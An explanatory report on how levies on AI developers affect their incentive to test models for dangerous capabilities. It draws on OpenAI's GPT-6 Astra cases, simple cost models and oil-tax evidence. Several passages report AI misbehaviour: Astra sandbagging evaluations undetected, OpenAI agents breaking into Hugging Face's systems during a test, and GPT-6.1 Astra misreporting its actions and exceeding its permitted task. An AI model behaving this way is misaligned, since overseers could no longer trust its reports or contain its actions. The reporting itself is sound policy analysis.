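# How Levies on AI Developers Affect the Search for Dangerous Capabilities

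## Dangerous-capability evaluation and the levies proposed for AI developers

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. A levy on AI developers is a compulsory charge on the companies that train the most capable models. Developers do much of the testing themselves, and finding a dangerous capability can lead them to delay or restrict a product. A levy changes how much of the resulting financial loss they bear.

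*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples are letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, attacking computer systems with unprecedented skill, and evading human control through deception. The definition says "could" because nobody knows in advance which models have these abilities. Developers train a model on a very broad collection of text, at first to predict what comes next, and abilities emerge that they did not plan and may not notice unless someone tests for them. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have such capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI,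 the developer of ChatGPT, placed its model GPT-6 Astra at the level of cyberattack capability that it calls Critical.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who could do harm with the AI model and how. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two routes to harm for Astra. Criminals could use the model to attack well-defended systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

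Testers then need tasks that resemble the threat. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a set of known software flaws that a model has to turn into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. That score proves little if the flaws were in its training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that were not in the set. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

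How much these evaluations reveal depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers switch off the safeguards that make a public model refuse, supply it with tools and computing time, and try different instructions. If they do this badly, the model looks safer than it is. A model can also spoil a test by underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to. Outsiders have a hard time checking elicitation because a low score could mean either that the model is harmless or that the testers made little effort. A developer that would rather not find anything can therefore test less thoroughly instead of falsifying a result.

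A threshold sets in advance which results count as dangerous. OpenAI takes its thresholds from its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on severe risks. A model reaches the Critical cyber level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them across many hardened, critical real-world systems. It also does so if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition is a benchmark score, so OpenAI has to judge whether a model meets it. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September 1, after further tests, it had concluded that Astra had reached it.

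Anderljung and colleagues propose that the assessed risk should determine whether a developer releases a model and, if so, whether with safeguards or without restriction. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, reports that existing regulations and company commitments also base important deployment decisions on these assessments. It warns that the measuring tools are poor. Benchmarks miss much of the complexity of the real world, and small choices in the design of a test can change its result a great deal.

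### Who runs evaluations

Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, which are safety reports released with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, lists separate evaluations for biological capabilities, cyber capabilities and self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to help improve AI systems. Developers know their models best and have the fullest access to them, but they also have the most to lose from what they find.

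Governments have set up their own testing institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately planting a way in. It then tested whether three OpenAI models could break in with their cyber safeguards disabled, and published the results on December 1 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 runs that an unrelated fault did not cut short, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

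In these tests, a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The network was also smaller and simpler than a real one and had no security staff watching it, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI still regards the results as a minimum, because the models' novel behaviour led it to believe they can probably do more than it has published.

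The test also gives some idea of where an evaluation's money goes. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, Engadget reports, while a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in tokens, the units of text developers charge for. At that price, twelve runs come to about $2,000, and the specialists' time must have cost far more.

Private evaluators make up the rest of the field. Irregular, a security firm, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research contributed an alignment evaluation to GPT-6 Astra's system card. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, gives an unusually exact timetable in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Its main finding was that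 an early version of the model, with the outer safety filters disabled, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request.

That looks like a cheap finding. OpenAI could repair the fault and still sell the model. Two other findings of 2026 cost it more.

### Two findings and their price

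OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after first announcing that the Critical level was possible. In between, it held back parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Only some of that delay is attributable to evaluation. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test that summer. Astra was not involved in that incident.

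The finding's more lasting costs are in the product, which became less valuable to some customers and more expensive to run. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced security work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a given flaw. At first OpenAI gave access for such work only to a small group of testers, and it planned to widen access for defenders later. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security. It also added monitoring to all external uses in which the model operates tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost".

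On November 5, OpenAI reintroduced part of the withheld capability in a specialised model for security researchers, described in its *GPT‑6 Cyber* and offered through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded to these results by tightening the default restrictions, and it concedes that the new model, although more capable, is less useful than the old one for permitted security work.

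OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. It shelved the release on September 28 because internal tests had shown more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it was permitted to do without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model was otherwise an improvement, writing better and handling complex jobs on its own.

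These tests found a bad tendency rather than a dangerous capability. *The Singapore Consensus* puts the two under one heading, and the difference matters little for the developer's incentives, because in both cases a test result was an obstacle to a sale.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That was between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October launch. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime and hoped to reuse the base of the shelved model, so it lost some weeks of extra earnings from a better product, plus any development work it could not recover.

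None of these accounts gives a figure for the lost revenue in either case. In both cases, the developer looked for dangerous capabilities, found something and disclosed it. The cases show that findings cost developers money, but not how often that cost keeps developers from looking, because developers don't announce tests they didn't run.

### Levies, deductions and fees

Proposals for charging developers differ in what the charge is based on and how it grows. Four terms describe most of them. The amounts in the examples are invented.

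| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on returns | A compulsory charge that rises with what a developer earns, whether the law counts revenue, profit or company value | At 5% of revenue, a developer pays $500 million on $10 billion and $1 billion on $20 billion |
| Marginal rate | The share of one more dollar earned, or one more unit of development, that the levy takes | With nothing due on the first $5 billion and 10% on the rest, a developer earning $10 billion pays 5% overall, at a marginal rate of 10% |
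| Deductible cost | A cost that the developer subtracts before working out the levy, so that the state bears part of it | Under a 20% levy on profit, $50 million of deductible testing lowers the levy by $10 million and costs the developer $40 million |
| Licence fee | A fixed sum for permission to develop or deploy, which does not rise with earnings | A developer pays $100 million whether it earns $1 billion or $20 billion |

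For a developer deciding whether to run one more test, a levy's marginal rate matters more than the total bill. A finding like the one about Astra's cyber skills removes some of the developer's earnings, and the marginal rate determines how the developer and the state split that loss. A licence fee, however large, has a marginal rate of zero, so a developer that has paid one bears the whole loss itself.

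One reason governments may want a levy is to discourage an activity, as a carbon tax discourages emissions. Such a levy has to fall on the thing that does the harm. A levy on all revenue takes the same share of income from formatting spreadsheets as from an unsafe hacking tool, so it may slow development in general while giving developers no particular reason to make their models safer.

A government that wants to share the gains of AI with the public needs AI development to continue and stay profitable, so it will look for a levy that changes developers' behaviour as little as possible.

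A levy could have the more modest aim of paying for oversight. The amount needed depends on the cost of evaluators, which has no fixed relation to developers' earnings, so a flat fee could raise it as well as a percentage could. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licensing as a way to enforce safety standards, and such a licence could come with or without a fee of this kind.

One levy can serve several of these aims, but the aims conflict. If a levy reduces frontier development, there is less to share, and any oversight budget that depends on the levy also shrinks, perhaps while the remaining models are becoming more dangerous.

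### The question for a levy

The information from a dangerous-capability evaluation mostly benefits people other than the developer. When OpenAI restricts what Astra will do for an attacker, OpenAI loses some business, and the hospital or bank that avoids the attack pays it nothing for the protection. A developer that considers only its own earnings will therefore test less than the public would want, with or without a levy. A levy on those earnings could widen or narrow that gap.

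A levy on profit could either increase or reduce a developer's incentive to look for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a finding would cut a developer's profit by $500 million. Under a levy with a marginal rate of 20%, the developer loses $400 million and the state loses $100 million in revenue, so the developer has less reason to avoid looking. But testing can also make money for developers, for instance by catching a fault that would have driven customers away, and the levy takes a fifth of that gain. If the law does not let developers deduct the cost of testing, they pay all of that cost but keep only four fifths of what testing earns them, which gives them less reason to test.

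No study appears to measure which effect is larger for AI developers. The answer has to come from analyzing incentives and from the experience of other industries. It depends on what the levy counts, which costs developers can deduct, and what they expect to find.

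## How a levy changes the developer's reason to look for dangers

### What a test is worth to the developer

A developer about to release a model doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is. A test costs c and, if there is a danger, finds it with probability q. Fixing a known danger costs m. If the developer releases the model with the danger undetected, it later loses D because customers leave or it has to pay damages.

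Without the test, the developer can expect to lose pD. With the test, it pays c for certain. It also pays m with probability pq, when the test finds the danger, and loses D with probability p(1 − q), when the test misses it. The difference between the two expected losses is the value of evaluation:

pq(D − m) − c

A test is worth running when the chance of finding a danger, multiplied by the saving from each find, exceeds the cost of the test. This simple calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that every repair is complete. It also assumes that D, the developer's cost of leaving a danger in, is larger than m, the cost of fixing it. If m is larger, a developer that cares only about money will release the model unrepaired whatever the result, so it gains nothing by testing.

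In this invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, a model brings in revenue of 1,000. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a test costing 20 has an 80% chance of finding the danger. Fixing the danger costs 100, while missing it costs 600 in lost sales, so each find saves 500. The test has an 8% chance overall of finding a danger, so it saves 40 on average, twice what it costs. The table shows how two levies change the amounts the developer itself bears.

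| | Undetected danger (D) | Fix (m) | Test (c) | Value of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 600 | 100 | 20 | 0.08 × 500 − 20 = +20 |
| 30% levy on profit, every cost deductible | 420 | 70 | 14 | 0.08 × 350 − 14 = +14 |
| 50% levy on revenue, no cost deductible | 300 | 100 | 20 | 0.08 × 200 − 20 = −4 |

Under the levy on profit, the state bears 30% of all losses and expenses, including lost sales and the cost of the test. Evaluation is worth less to the developer, but its value stays positive, as it would at any rate below 100%. The developer therefore earns less but makes the same decision as it would without the levy. Economists call such a tax neutral.

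The levy on revenue gives the state half of the sales that the test would protect, but the developer still pays for the test and the fix in full. Testing is no longer profitable once the rate passes about 42%. Above about 83%, the developer wouldn't even fix a danger it already knew about, because spending 100 on the fix would save it less than 100 in sales after the levy.

The result depends on what makes up the cost of 20. Testing takes time, and a developer that delays a release to finish a test loses sales, half of which the state would have taken under the 50% levy. If lost sales account for 10 of the 20, the developer bears only 15. The value of evaluation is then +1, so the developer runs the test.

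### When a levy gives more reason to test

In that example the developer could fix the danger and keep selling. OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra instead. Suppose that withholding the model is the only remedy, so m is the whole revenue of 1,000. Suppose also that an undetected danger would cost the developer 1,200 in damages to the people harmed. Finding a danger then saves the developer only 1,200 − 1,000 = 200. The value of evaluation is 0.08 × 200 − 20 = −4, so a developer that pays no levy doesn't test.

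A 30% levy on revenue reverses this. The developer would have kept only 700 of the revenue, so withholding the model costs it 700, while the damages it avoids are still 1,200. Each danger it finds therefore saves it 500, and the value of evaluation rises to +20. The developer is now willing to look for dangers because withholding a dangerous model costs it less.

A levy on revenue reduces the amount a developer loses when sales fall, but doesn't change its other costs. It therefore discourages testing when an undetected danger would mainly drive customers away, and encourages testing when the remedy would mainly reduce sales. Real findings lead to both lost sales and other costs. After its finding about Astra's cyber skills, OpenAI turned away some business and used computing power for extra monitoring. A revenue levy would have reduced only the loss from the business it turned away.

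The reversal also depends on whether the developer can deduct damages from the profit on which it pays the levy. If it can deduct damages along with all its other costs, a 30% levy changes the value of evaluation from −4 to −2.8, and the developer still doesn't test. If it can deduct its other costs but not damages, the value is 0.08 × (1,200 − 700) − 14 = +26, and the developer tests.

### How thoroughly the developer looks

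In practice, the developer chooses how much to spend on testing, rather than being offered a single test at a fixed price as assumed so far. Paying for more experts and computing time raises the chance of finding a danger, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A simple formula for this is q = c/(c + 5), where c is the amount spent and q is the chance of finding a danger if there is one. Spending 5 gives a 50% chance, spending 20 gives 80%, and spending 45 gives 90%.

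The developer does best to spend on testing until one more dollar yields exactly one dollar of expected savings. This happens when p(D − m)q′(c) = 1, where q′(c) is the rate at which the detection probability rises with spending. Without a levy, the developer in the first example would spend 10.8 and find 68% of dangers. It would not buy the test costing 20, because the extra 9.2 of spending would add less than 9.2 in expected savings.

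A levy on profit with every cost deductible multiplies both the savings and the spending by the same factor, so the developer still spends 10.8. Under the 50% levy on revenue, it spends 5 and finds half of all dangers. The same levy made the developer cancel the fixed test, but a developer that can choose how hard to look can test less thoroughly instead. With this formula, it stops testing entirely only when the rate reaches 75%. In the example where withholding is the only remedy, the levy on revenue increases the developer's spending, from 5 without a levy to 10.8 at a rate of 30%.

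This effect of a levy is hard to see because outsiders can't easily check elicitation. A developer whose detection rate has fallen from 68% to 50% can publish a safety report that looks much the same as before. A law that only requires developers to test wouldn't prevent that decline, because the developer would still be testing.

### Capabilities that are also products

Some dangerous capabilities are worth a lot of money, such as the hacking skills that OpenAI offers to security researchers in GPT-6 Cyber. Developers therefore have a commercial reason, apart from safety, to find out what their models can do, and a levy affects that reason too.

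Let S be the developer's search effort, measured as the probability of finding a valuable capability, and let V be the prize, the amount that the capability would earn. Searching costs KS²/2, where K is a constant. Because S is squared, doubling the chance of success costs four times as much. Under a levy with marginal rate t, the developer keeps (1 − t)V if it succeeds. If it can't deduct its search costs, it chooses S to make

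(1 − t)VS − KS²/2

as large as possible, which gives S = (1 − t)V/K. If it can deduct them, and the state refunds its share in cash when the developer has no income to deduct from, the levy shrinks both terms by the same factor. Effort is then V/K, exactly as it would be without a levy.

With a prize of 1,000 and K at 2,000, a developer that pays no levy searches until it has a 50% chance of success and spends 250. A 30% levy without deductions lowers the chance to 35% and the spending to 122.5. Spending falls by about half because the developer drops the most expensive efforts first.

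The refund matters because most of the risk in a search is that it finds nothing. A developer with large profits elsewhere can deduct the cost of a failed search from them. Unless the state refunds the loss in cash or lets the developer carry it forward at full value, a developer without other profits bears the whole cost of a failed search but still pays the levy on a successful one.

Developers who search less bring fewer dangerous capabilities to market on purpose, but that doesn't necessarily make their models safer. A trained model has its abilities whether or not the developer has looked for them, and a user may find one that the developer missed.

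### Gochenour and Caplan on taxing discoveries

Economists have had this argument before about taxes on land. The nineteenth-century American economist Henry George wanted to replace all other taxes with a single tax on the unimproved value of land, meaning its value without buildings or other work done on it. Unlike a tax on wages, which can make people work less, a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so many economists have accepted that even a very high one would do no damage to the economy.

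Gochenour and Caplan (2013), in *An entrepreneurial critique of Georgism*, object that this overlooks discovery, since people can learn more about land even though the amount of it is fixed. A wiki on George's ideas describes their model in *An Entrepreneurial Critique of Georgism (Gochenour & Caplan)*. Landowners pay to find out what their land is good for, and they keep searching until a little more effort costs as much as they expect it to bring in. On average they earn only a normal return. Gochenour and Caplan call the apparent windfall from striking oil a quasi-rent, a return that rewards the search. Taxing part of that return discourages searching, and taxing all of it ends the search.

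In a 2012 post on the economics site Econlib, Caplan imagined an empty lot with oil under it that is worth $1 million after extraction costs and takes $900,000 to find. Under a 99% tax, an owner who already knows about the oil still pumps it, because doing so leaves the owner with $10,000. An owner who has not yet looked would spend $900,000 to keep $10,000, a loss of $890,000, and so does not look.

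The argument extends beyond minerals. In *Progress or Poverty*, an essay for the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Gochenour imagines a man who buys an empty lot, canvasses the neighbourhood and opens a barbecue restaurant. It does well for ten years and then burns down. The empty lot is now worth more than when he bought it, because everyone knows that a restaurant can succeed there. A tax on the lot's unimproved value would include the value of that knowledge.

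In one Georgist reply, the economist Fred Foldvary argues that Gochenour and Caplan have misunderstood what land is. In a comment that Gochenour quotes in his essay, Foldvary says that the value exploration adds to a site is a capital good, which a land tax would not touch. Gochenour answers that market research and trial and error add value in the same way, and that exempting all of this would leave no separate land value to tax. At the least, a tax office would have trouble separating the value of the oil from the value of knowing that it is there.

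Another reply is to tax only part of the value. *Objection*, a page on the same Georgist wiki, reports that the writer Lars Doucet would take about 85% of land value and subsidise exploration. In Caplan's example the lower rate isn't enough on its own, because the owner would keep $150,000 after spending $900,000. Any rate above 10% would stop that search. An 85% tax leaves a profit only on searches that cost less than 15% of what they find, so costlier searches would depend on the subsidy.

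Deducting the cost of search goes further. When a reader asked about this under Caplan's post on Econlib, Gochenour replied that it would "definitely help", though people search for things other than natural resources. If the state takes 99% of the find but also bears 99% of the search cost, the owner in the example makes $1,000 instead of losing $890,000.

Georgists also point out that most land value is in cities, where anyone can look up what a plot is worth. *Objection* concedes that nobody has measured how much land value depends on discovery, which both sides need to know.

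Neither side was writing about AI, but a trained model resembles the empty lot because the developer owns it without knowing everything it can do. The point about cities also applies. Much of a model's revenue comes from well-known abilities, such as writing and programming, and a levy on that revenue doesn't discourage anyone from discovering them. The levy mainly discourages developers from looking for abilities they haven't found yet. Unlike land, models aren't in fixed supply, so a levy can also discourage developers from building them.

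### Evidence from oil exploration

Oil companies spend heavily to find out what is underground, and governments have taxed them both with and without deductions. In *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026) studied 84 changes in production taxes between 2000 and 2019, 54 of them increases and 30 cuts. These taxes take a share of gross output or income, and companies can't deduct their costs, so they resemble a levy on AI revenue. The researchers compared each company's activity where the tax changed with its activity elsewhere in the same years.

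Raising the tax by one percentage point reduced spending on exploration by 2.6% on average and the amount of oil discovered by about 4.3%. The effect on exploration grew with time, from 2.2% in the first five years to 4.1% later. An alternative method, which also counts the years when a company didn't explore, gives a smaller and less precise average reduction of 1.5%. As in Caplan's example, companies searched less for new oil, but their production from existing conventional fields didn't change.

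The search formula with the squared cost predicts that spending rises by 2% when the after-tax prize rises by 1%. Ahlvik and colleagues found that oil exploration rose by 1.96% for every 1% rise in the after-tax oil price. The close match is partly luck, since the formula also predicts that discoveries respond less strongly than spending, and in the oil data they responded more strongly.

An earlier version of the study, by Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2022), also looked at 46 changes in taxes on oil profits, which let companies deduct their costs or claim them back. Each percentage point of profit tax reduced exploration by 0.9%, compared with 3.0% for each point of production tax, and had no detectable effect on discoveries. In theory, a profit tax shouldn't have reduced exploration either. Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues suggest that some costs weren't deductible, or that companies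 short of money had to wait too long for their deductions. The 2026 version no longer estimates the effect of profit taxes, because their rules differ so much from country to country. The 0.9% is therefore a rough figure, but theory does predict that a profit tax reduces exploration less than a production tax.

*Rent Taxation for Nonrenewable Resources* (Lund, 2009) found that studies of taxes on resource profits reach very different conclusions, depending on their assumptions and methods. *Taxation and investment decisions in petroleum* (Davis and Lund, 2018) argues that high rates must come with generous deductions if companies are to keep investing, and adds that economists dispute how generous the deductions must be. Part of the problem is that companies have to decide how much an uncertain future deduction is worth to them now.

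Norway provides a test of this because it taxes petroleum profits at 78%, which makes deductions valuable. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Norwegian tax regime for petroleum exploration* (2018) explains that a neutral tax must let companies deduct costs at the same rate it taxes their income. A company with profits from other fields can deduct exploration costs at once. A company without profits would have to carry its losses forward with interest, and could claim back the remainder if it left the industry. From 2005, such a company could instead ask the state each year for 78% of its exploration costs in cash, so a newcomer that spent $100 million on a dry well got $78 million back.

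The ministry maintains that the refund changed only when companies received their money, because interest on carried-forward losses already preserved the money's value. The ministry had a reason to argue this, as it was defending the refund against a complaint by Bellona, an environmental organisation, that the refund was unlawful state aid. According to OE Digital's *Norway Oil Exploration Refunds Are Not State Aid*, the European Free Trade Association's Surveillance Authority rejected the complaint because it found that the rule didn't favour particular companies.

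*Resource Investments and the Timing of Tax Deductions* (Ahlvik and Harding, 2025) found that the refund raised investment in exploration by 63% and the number of discoveries by 23%, using company data from Norway and the UK for 1995–2015. If the refund changed only the timing of deductions, companies that could borrow freely should have explored as much as before. Companies that were probably short of finance responded most, and the projects they took on were profitable on average. The old system had therefore been preventing worthwhile searches, even though the state was nominally already paying its share.

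The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration* gives some reason for caution about crediting the refund alone. The refund was one of three measures that Norway introduced between 2000 and 2005 to attract new companies. The others let companies qualify in advance and reissued unused acreage. The directorate says all three helped bring about the exploration boom of 2005–2014, but it calls the oil price the most important single factor throughout. The British data help control for the oil price, since companies in the UK faced the same world price. In 2022, Norway replaced the refund with a cash-flow tax, under which companies deduct investments immediately.

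The oil evidence is most useful for understanding how a levy would affect AI developers' search for products. It suggests that a levy without deductions would noticeably reduce that search, and that a deduction would do little for a developer without profits unless the state paid it out in cash. The figure of 2.6% per point won't transfer to AI, because the average reform in the oil data changed the tax by only about five points, and wells and software tests have very different costs.

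The evidence is weaker on the search for dangers. An oil company explores in the hope of finding oil, whereas a developer tests in the hope of finding no dangers and gains from finding one only because missing it would be worse. Oil taxes therefore can't show whether a levy on revenue would make developers more willing to learn about dangers, as it did in the example where the only remedy was to withhold the model.

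### Harm to others and limited liability

The developer compares the cost of a test with its own losses. The public cares about the total harm, H, which can be far larger than D, since many victims will never receive compensation. Leaving aside who pays whom, the value of a test to society is

pq(H − m) − c

The levy doesn't appear in this formula because it only transfers money from the developer to the state. In the first example, if an undetected danger would do 5,000 of harm in total, the test costing 20 is worth 0.08 × 4,900 − 20 = 372 to society. It is worth 20 to a developer that pays no levy and −4 to one that pays half its revenue. If the developer can choose how much to spend, the best amount for society is 44.5, which would find 90% of dangers, but the developer prefers to spend 10.8 and find 68%.

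The gap between 10.8 and 44.5 exists without any levy. The 50% levy on revenue widens it by lowering the developer's spending to 5, while a fully deductible levy on profit does not change it. Neither levy makes the developer account for harm to others, because neither depends on whether the model is dangerous. Competition can widen the gap further, since a developer that stops to test may lose customers to one that doesn't.

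A levy can also make a developer too cautious. Suppose a model would earn 1,000 and cause 900 of harm, and the developer would have to pay for all of that harm. In purely monetary terms, releasing the model would leave society 100 better off, or more if users get more out of it than they pay. Under a 30% levy on revenue, the developer would keep 700 and pay 900 in compensation, so it would withhold the model. However, this example depends on full compensation and moderate harm, and the dangers that evaluators worry about most are much larger.

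If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, D would equal H. Limited liability prevents this. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, any additional harm costs the company nothing. A developer with assets of 1,200 has the same financial reason to test for a danger that would cause 5,000 of harm as for one that would cause 50,000.

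In the example where withholding the model was the only remedy, the developer may pay damages of only 1,200 because that is all it has. If it had to pay for the full harm of 5,000, each find would save it 4,000, and the test would be worth 0.08 × 4,000 − 20 = 300. With its liability limited to 1,200, the test is worth −4, so the developer doesn't look.

The 30% levy in the example made testing worthwhile by lowering the cost of withholding the model from 1,000 to 700 while the damages stayed at 1,200, but this works only if the developer has enough other money to pay those damages. Suppose its assets of 1,200 consist of 1,000 from this model and 200 from elsewhere. The levy reduces them to 900, so that is the most it can lose. Each danger it finds then saves it 900 − 700 = 200, the same as without the levy, and the value of evaluation returns to −4. If the danger comes to pass, the developer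 ends up with nothing either way, and the levy only changes how its money is divided between the state and the victims.

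## What the levy is charged on, and how evaluation costs are treated

How a levy affects testing depends on its base, the quantity being taxed. Some bases make the state share the developer's testing costs, while others add to them.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey the bases governments could use for a levy. They recommend no single base and argue that the choice should depend on the levy's purpose. A levy that matches catastrophic risk is especially hard to design, because nobody can say in advance how likely or how large the harm would be. Proposed levies therefore tend to be based on something easier to measure, such as money, computing power or shares.

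The table applies seven levy bases to the first example of the basic model. In that example, a test costs $20 million, a repair costs $100 million and an undetected danger costs $600 million, and evaluation is worth $20 million without a levy. The rates are invented and would raise very different sums, so the table shows how each base works but can't be used to rank them.

| Base | Invented levy | Value of evaluation |
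|---|---|---|
| Profit | 30%, with the state refunding its share of losses | +14 |
| Profit above a normal return | 50%, with no refund for losses | +29 |
| Revenue | 50% of all sales | −4 |
| Tokens sold | 50% of sales to final consumers, who make up 40% of the market | +10.4 |
| Computing power | 50% on top of the price, where computing is half the cost of tests and repairs | +13 |
| Training data | 300 for each model trained, where the repair is to train a new model | −4 |
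| Company shares | Half of the developer's shares | +10 |

### Profit and the treatment of losses

Corporate income taxes are already charged on profit, and a government could add a surcharge for AI companies. If every cost is deductible and the developer has profits to deduct them from, a 30% levy lowers the value of evaluation only to +14.

A company that spends more on training than it earns owes no levy on profit. If it expects to keep making losses, the test is still worth +20. But a developer may well test while it is making losses and earn profits later. If it can't carry its losses forward, it bears the full cost of 20 for the test, and the levy later takes 30% of what the test saves, so the test is worth 0.08 × 350 − 20 = +8.

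Carrying losses forward recovers part of the difference. If the developer's first profit comes five years later, and it discounts future money at 10% a year, a deduction that saves it 6 at that point is worth 3.7 today. The value of evaluation rises to +11.7. Interest on the unused losses, or a cash refund like the one Norway paid to oil companies, would bring the value back to +14.

Slow deductions matter less for a developer that is already profitable. According to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, American companies used to deduct research costs over five years, but since July 2025 they have been able to deduct domestic research costs immediately. In the example, deducting a test's cost of 20 over five years instead of immediately would cost a profitable developer only about 1, provided the law counted the test as research.

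### Profit above a normal return

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is the minimum investors need to take the risk, from economic rent, which is anything above that. Investors would have invested without the rent, so a government can tax it heavily without discouraging them. Korinek and Lockwood expect rents to grow if a few companies come to dominate AI. The paper covers how governments can raise money and leaves out taxes meant to reduce AI's risks.

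Separating rent from the normal return is difficult. In theory, a cash-flow tax separates them by letting companies deduct investments in full at once but not the interest on their debts. Such a tax has to treat gains and losses alike, which Korinek and Lockwood consider hard to put into practice. A high profit may also be the return on a risky investment that happened to succeed. If ten research projects cost 100 each, and one brings in 1,100 while nine fail, the successful project appears to have earned 1,000%, but the investor has earned 10% overall. A tax on the successful project's apparent rent could turn that overall gain into a loss. Gochenour and Caplan raised the same problem using the example of oil under an empty lot.

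A levy that does not refund losses can unexpectedly make testing for dangers more worthwhile to a developer. Suppose the developer in the example has other costs of 600, so its profit is 400, and the levy takes half of any profit above 300. Testing costs 20 and reduces the taxed profit, so the state bears 10 of it. The state also bears 40 of the 100 that a repair costs. An undetected danger costs 600, but the state loses at most 50 of that because the taxed profit is wiped out, and the developer bears the rest. Because the levy makes precautions cheaper for the developer but leaves it with nearly all the cost of a disaster, evaluation is worth +29, more than without any levy. If the state also paid half of any shortfall below 300, the value would be +10.

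A one-sided levy of this kind therefore discourages risky searches for new products but encourages precautions. This holds only if the developer is profitable and its possible loss is much larger than the profit the levy applies to. A developer already making losses gets no help with the cost of its tests.

Faivre and Cen suggest that excess-profit taxes may suit the risks of large general-purpose models because they reach the companies that gain most from these models. They add that such a tax falls equally on profits from beneficial and harmful uses. The tax may incidentally encourage testing, as in the example, but it takes the same share from a developer that found and fixed a danger as from an equally profitable one that never looked for any.

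### Revenue and tokens sold

The 50% levy on revenue lowers the value of evaluation to −4 because the state shares the lost sales but not the cost of tests and repairs. The digital services taxes that many European countries apply to large online companies work similarly. Korinek and Lockwood see a role for such taxes on AI services as long as they fall only on final consumers, since taxing sales between businesses would distort production.

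Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on AI tokens, set as a percentage of the bill for running a model. At a rate of 10%, a customer's $100 bill would incur a $10 tax. Only companies with revenue above a threshold would pay it, and only on final consumption, so a company that bought tokens to run a chatbot for other businesses would be exempt. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, even if the model ran elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues propose the tax to protect government budgets from a fall in revenue from wage taxes, not as a safety measure.

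Developers could under-report their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the companies that rent out computing power to check the figures in three stages. An auditor would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, the developer would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, the auditor would look inside the system. Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers haven't yet solved the first two stages. The tax would also miss companies that run freely available models on their own machines.

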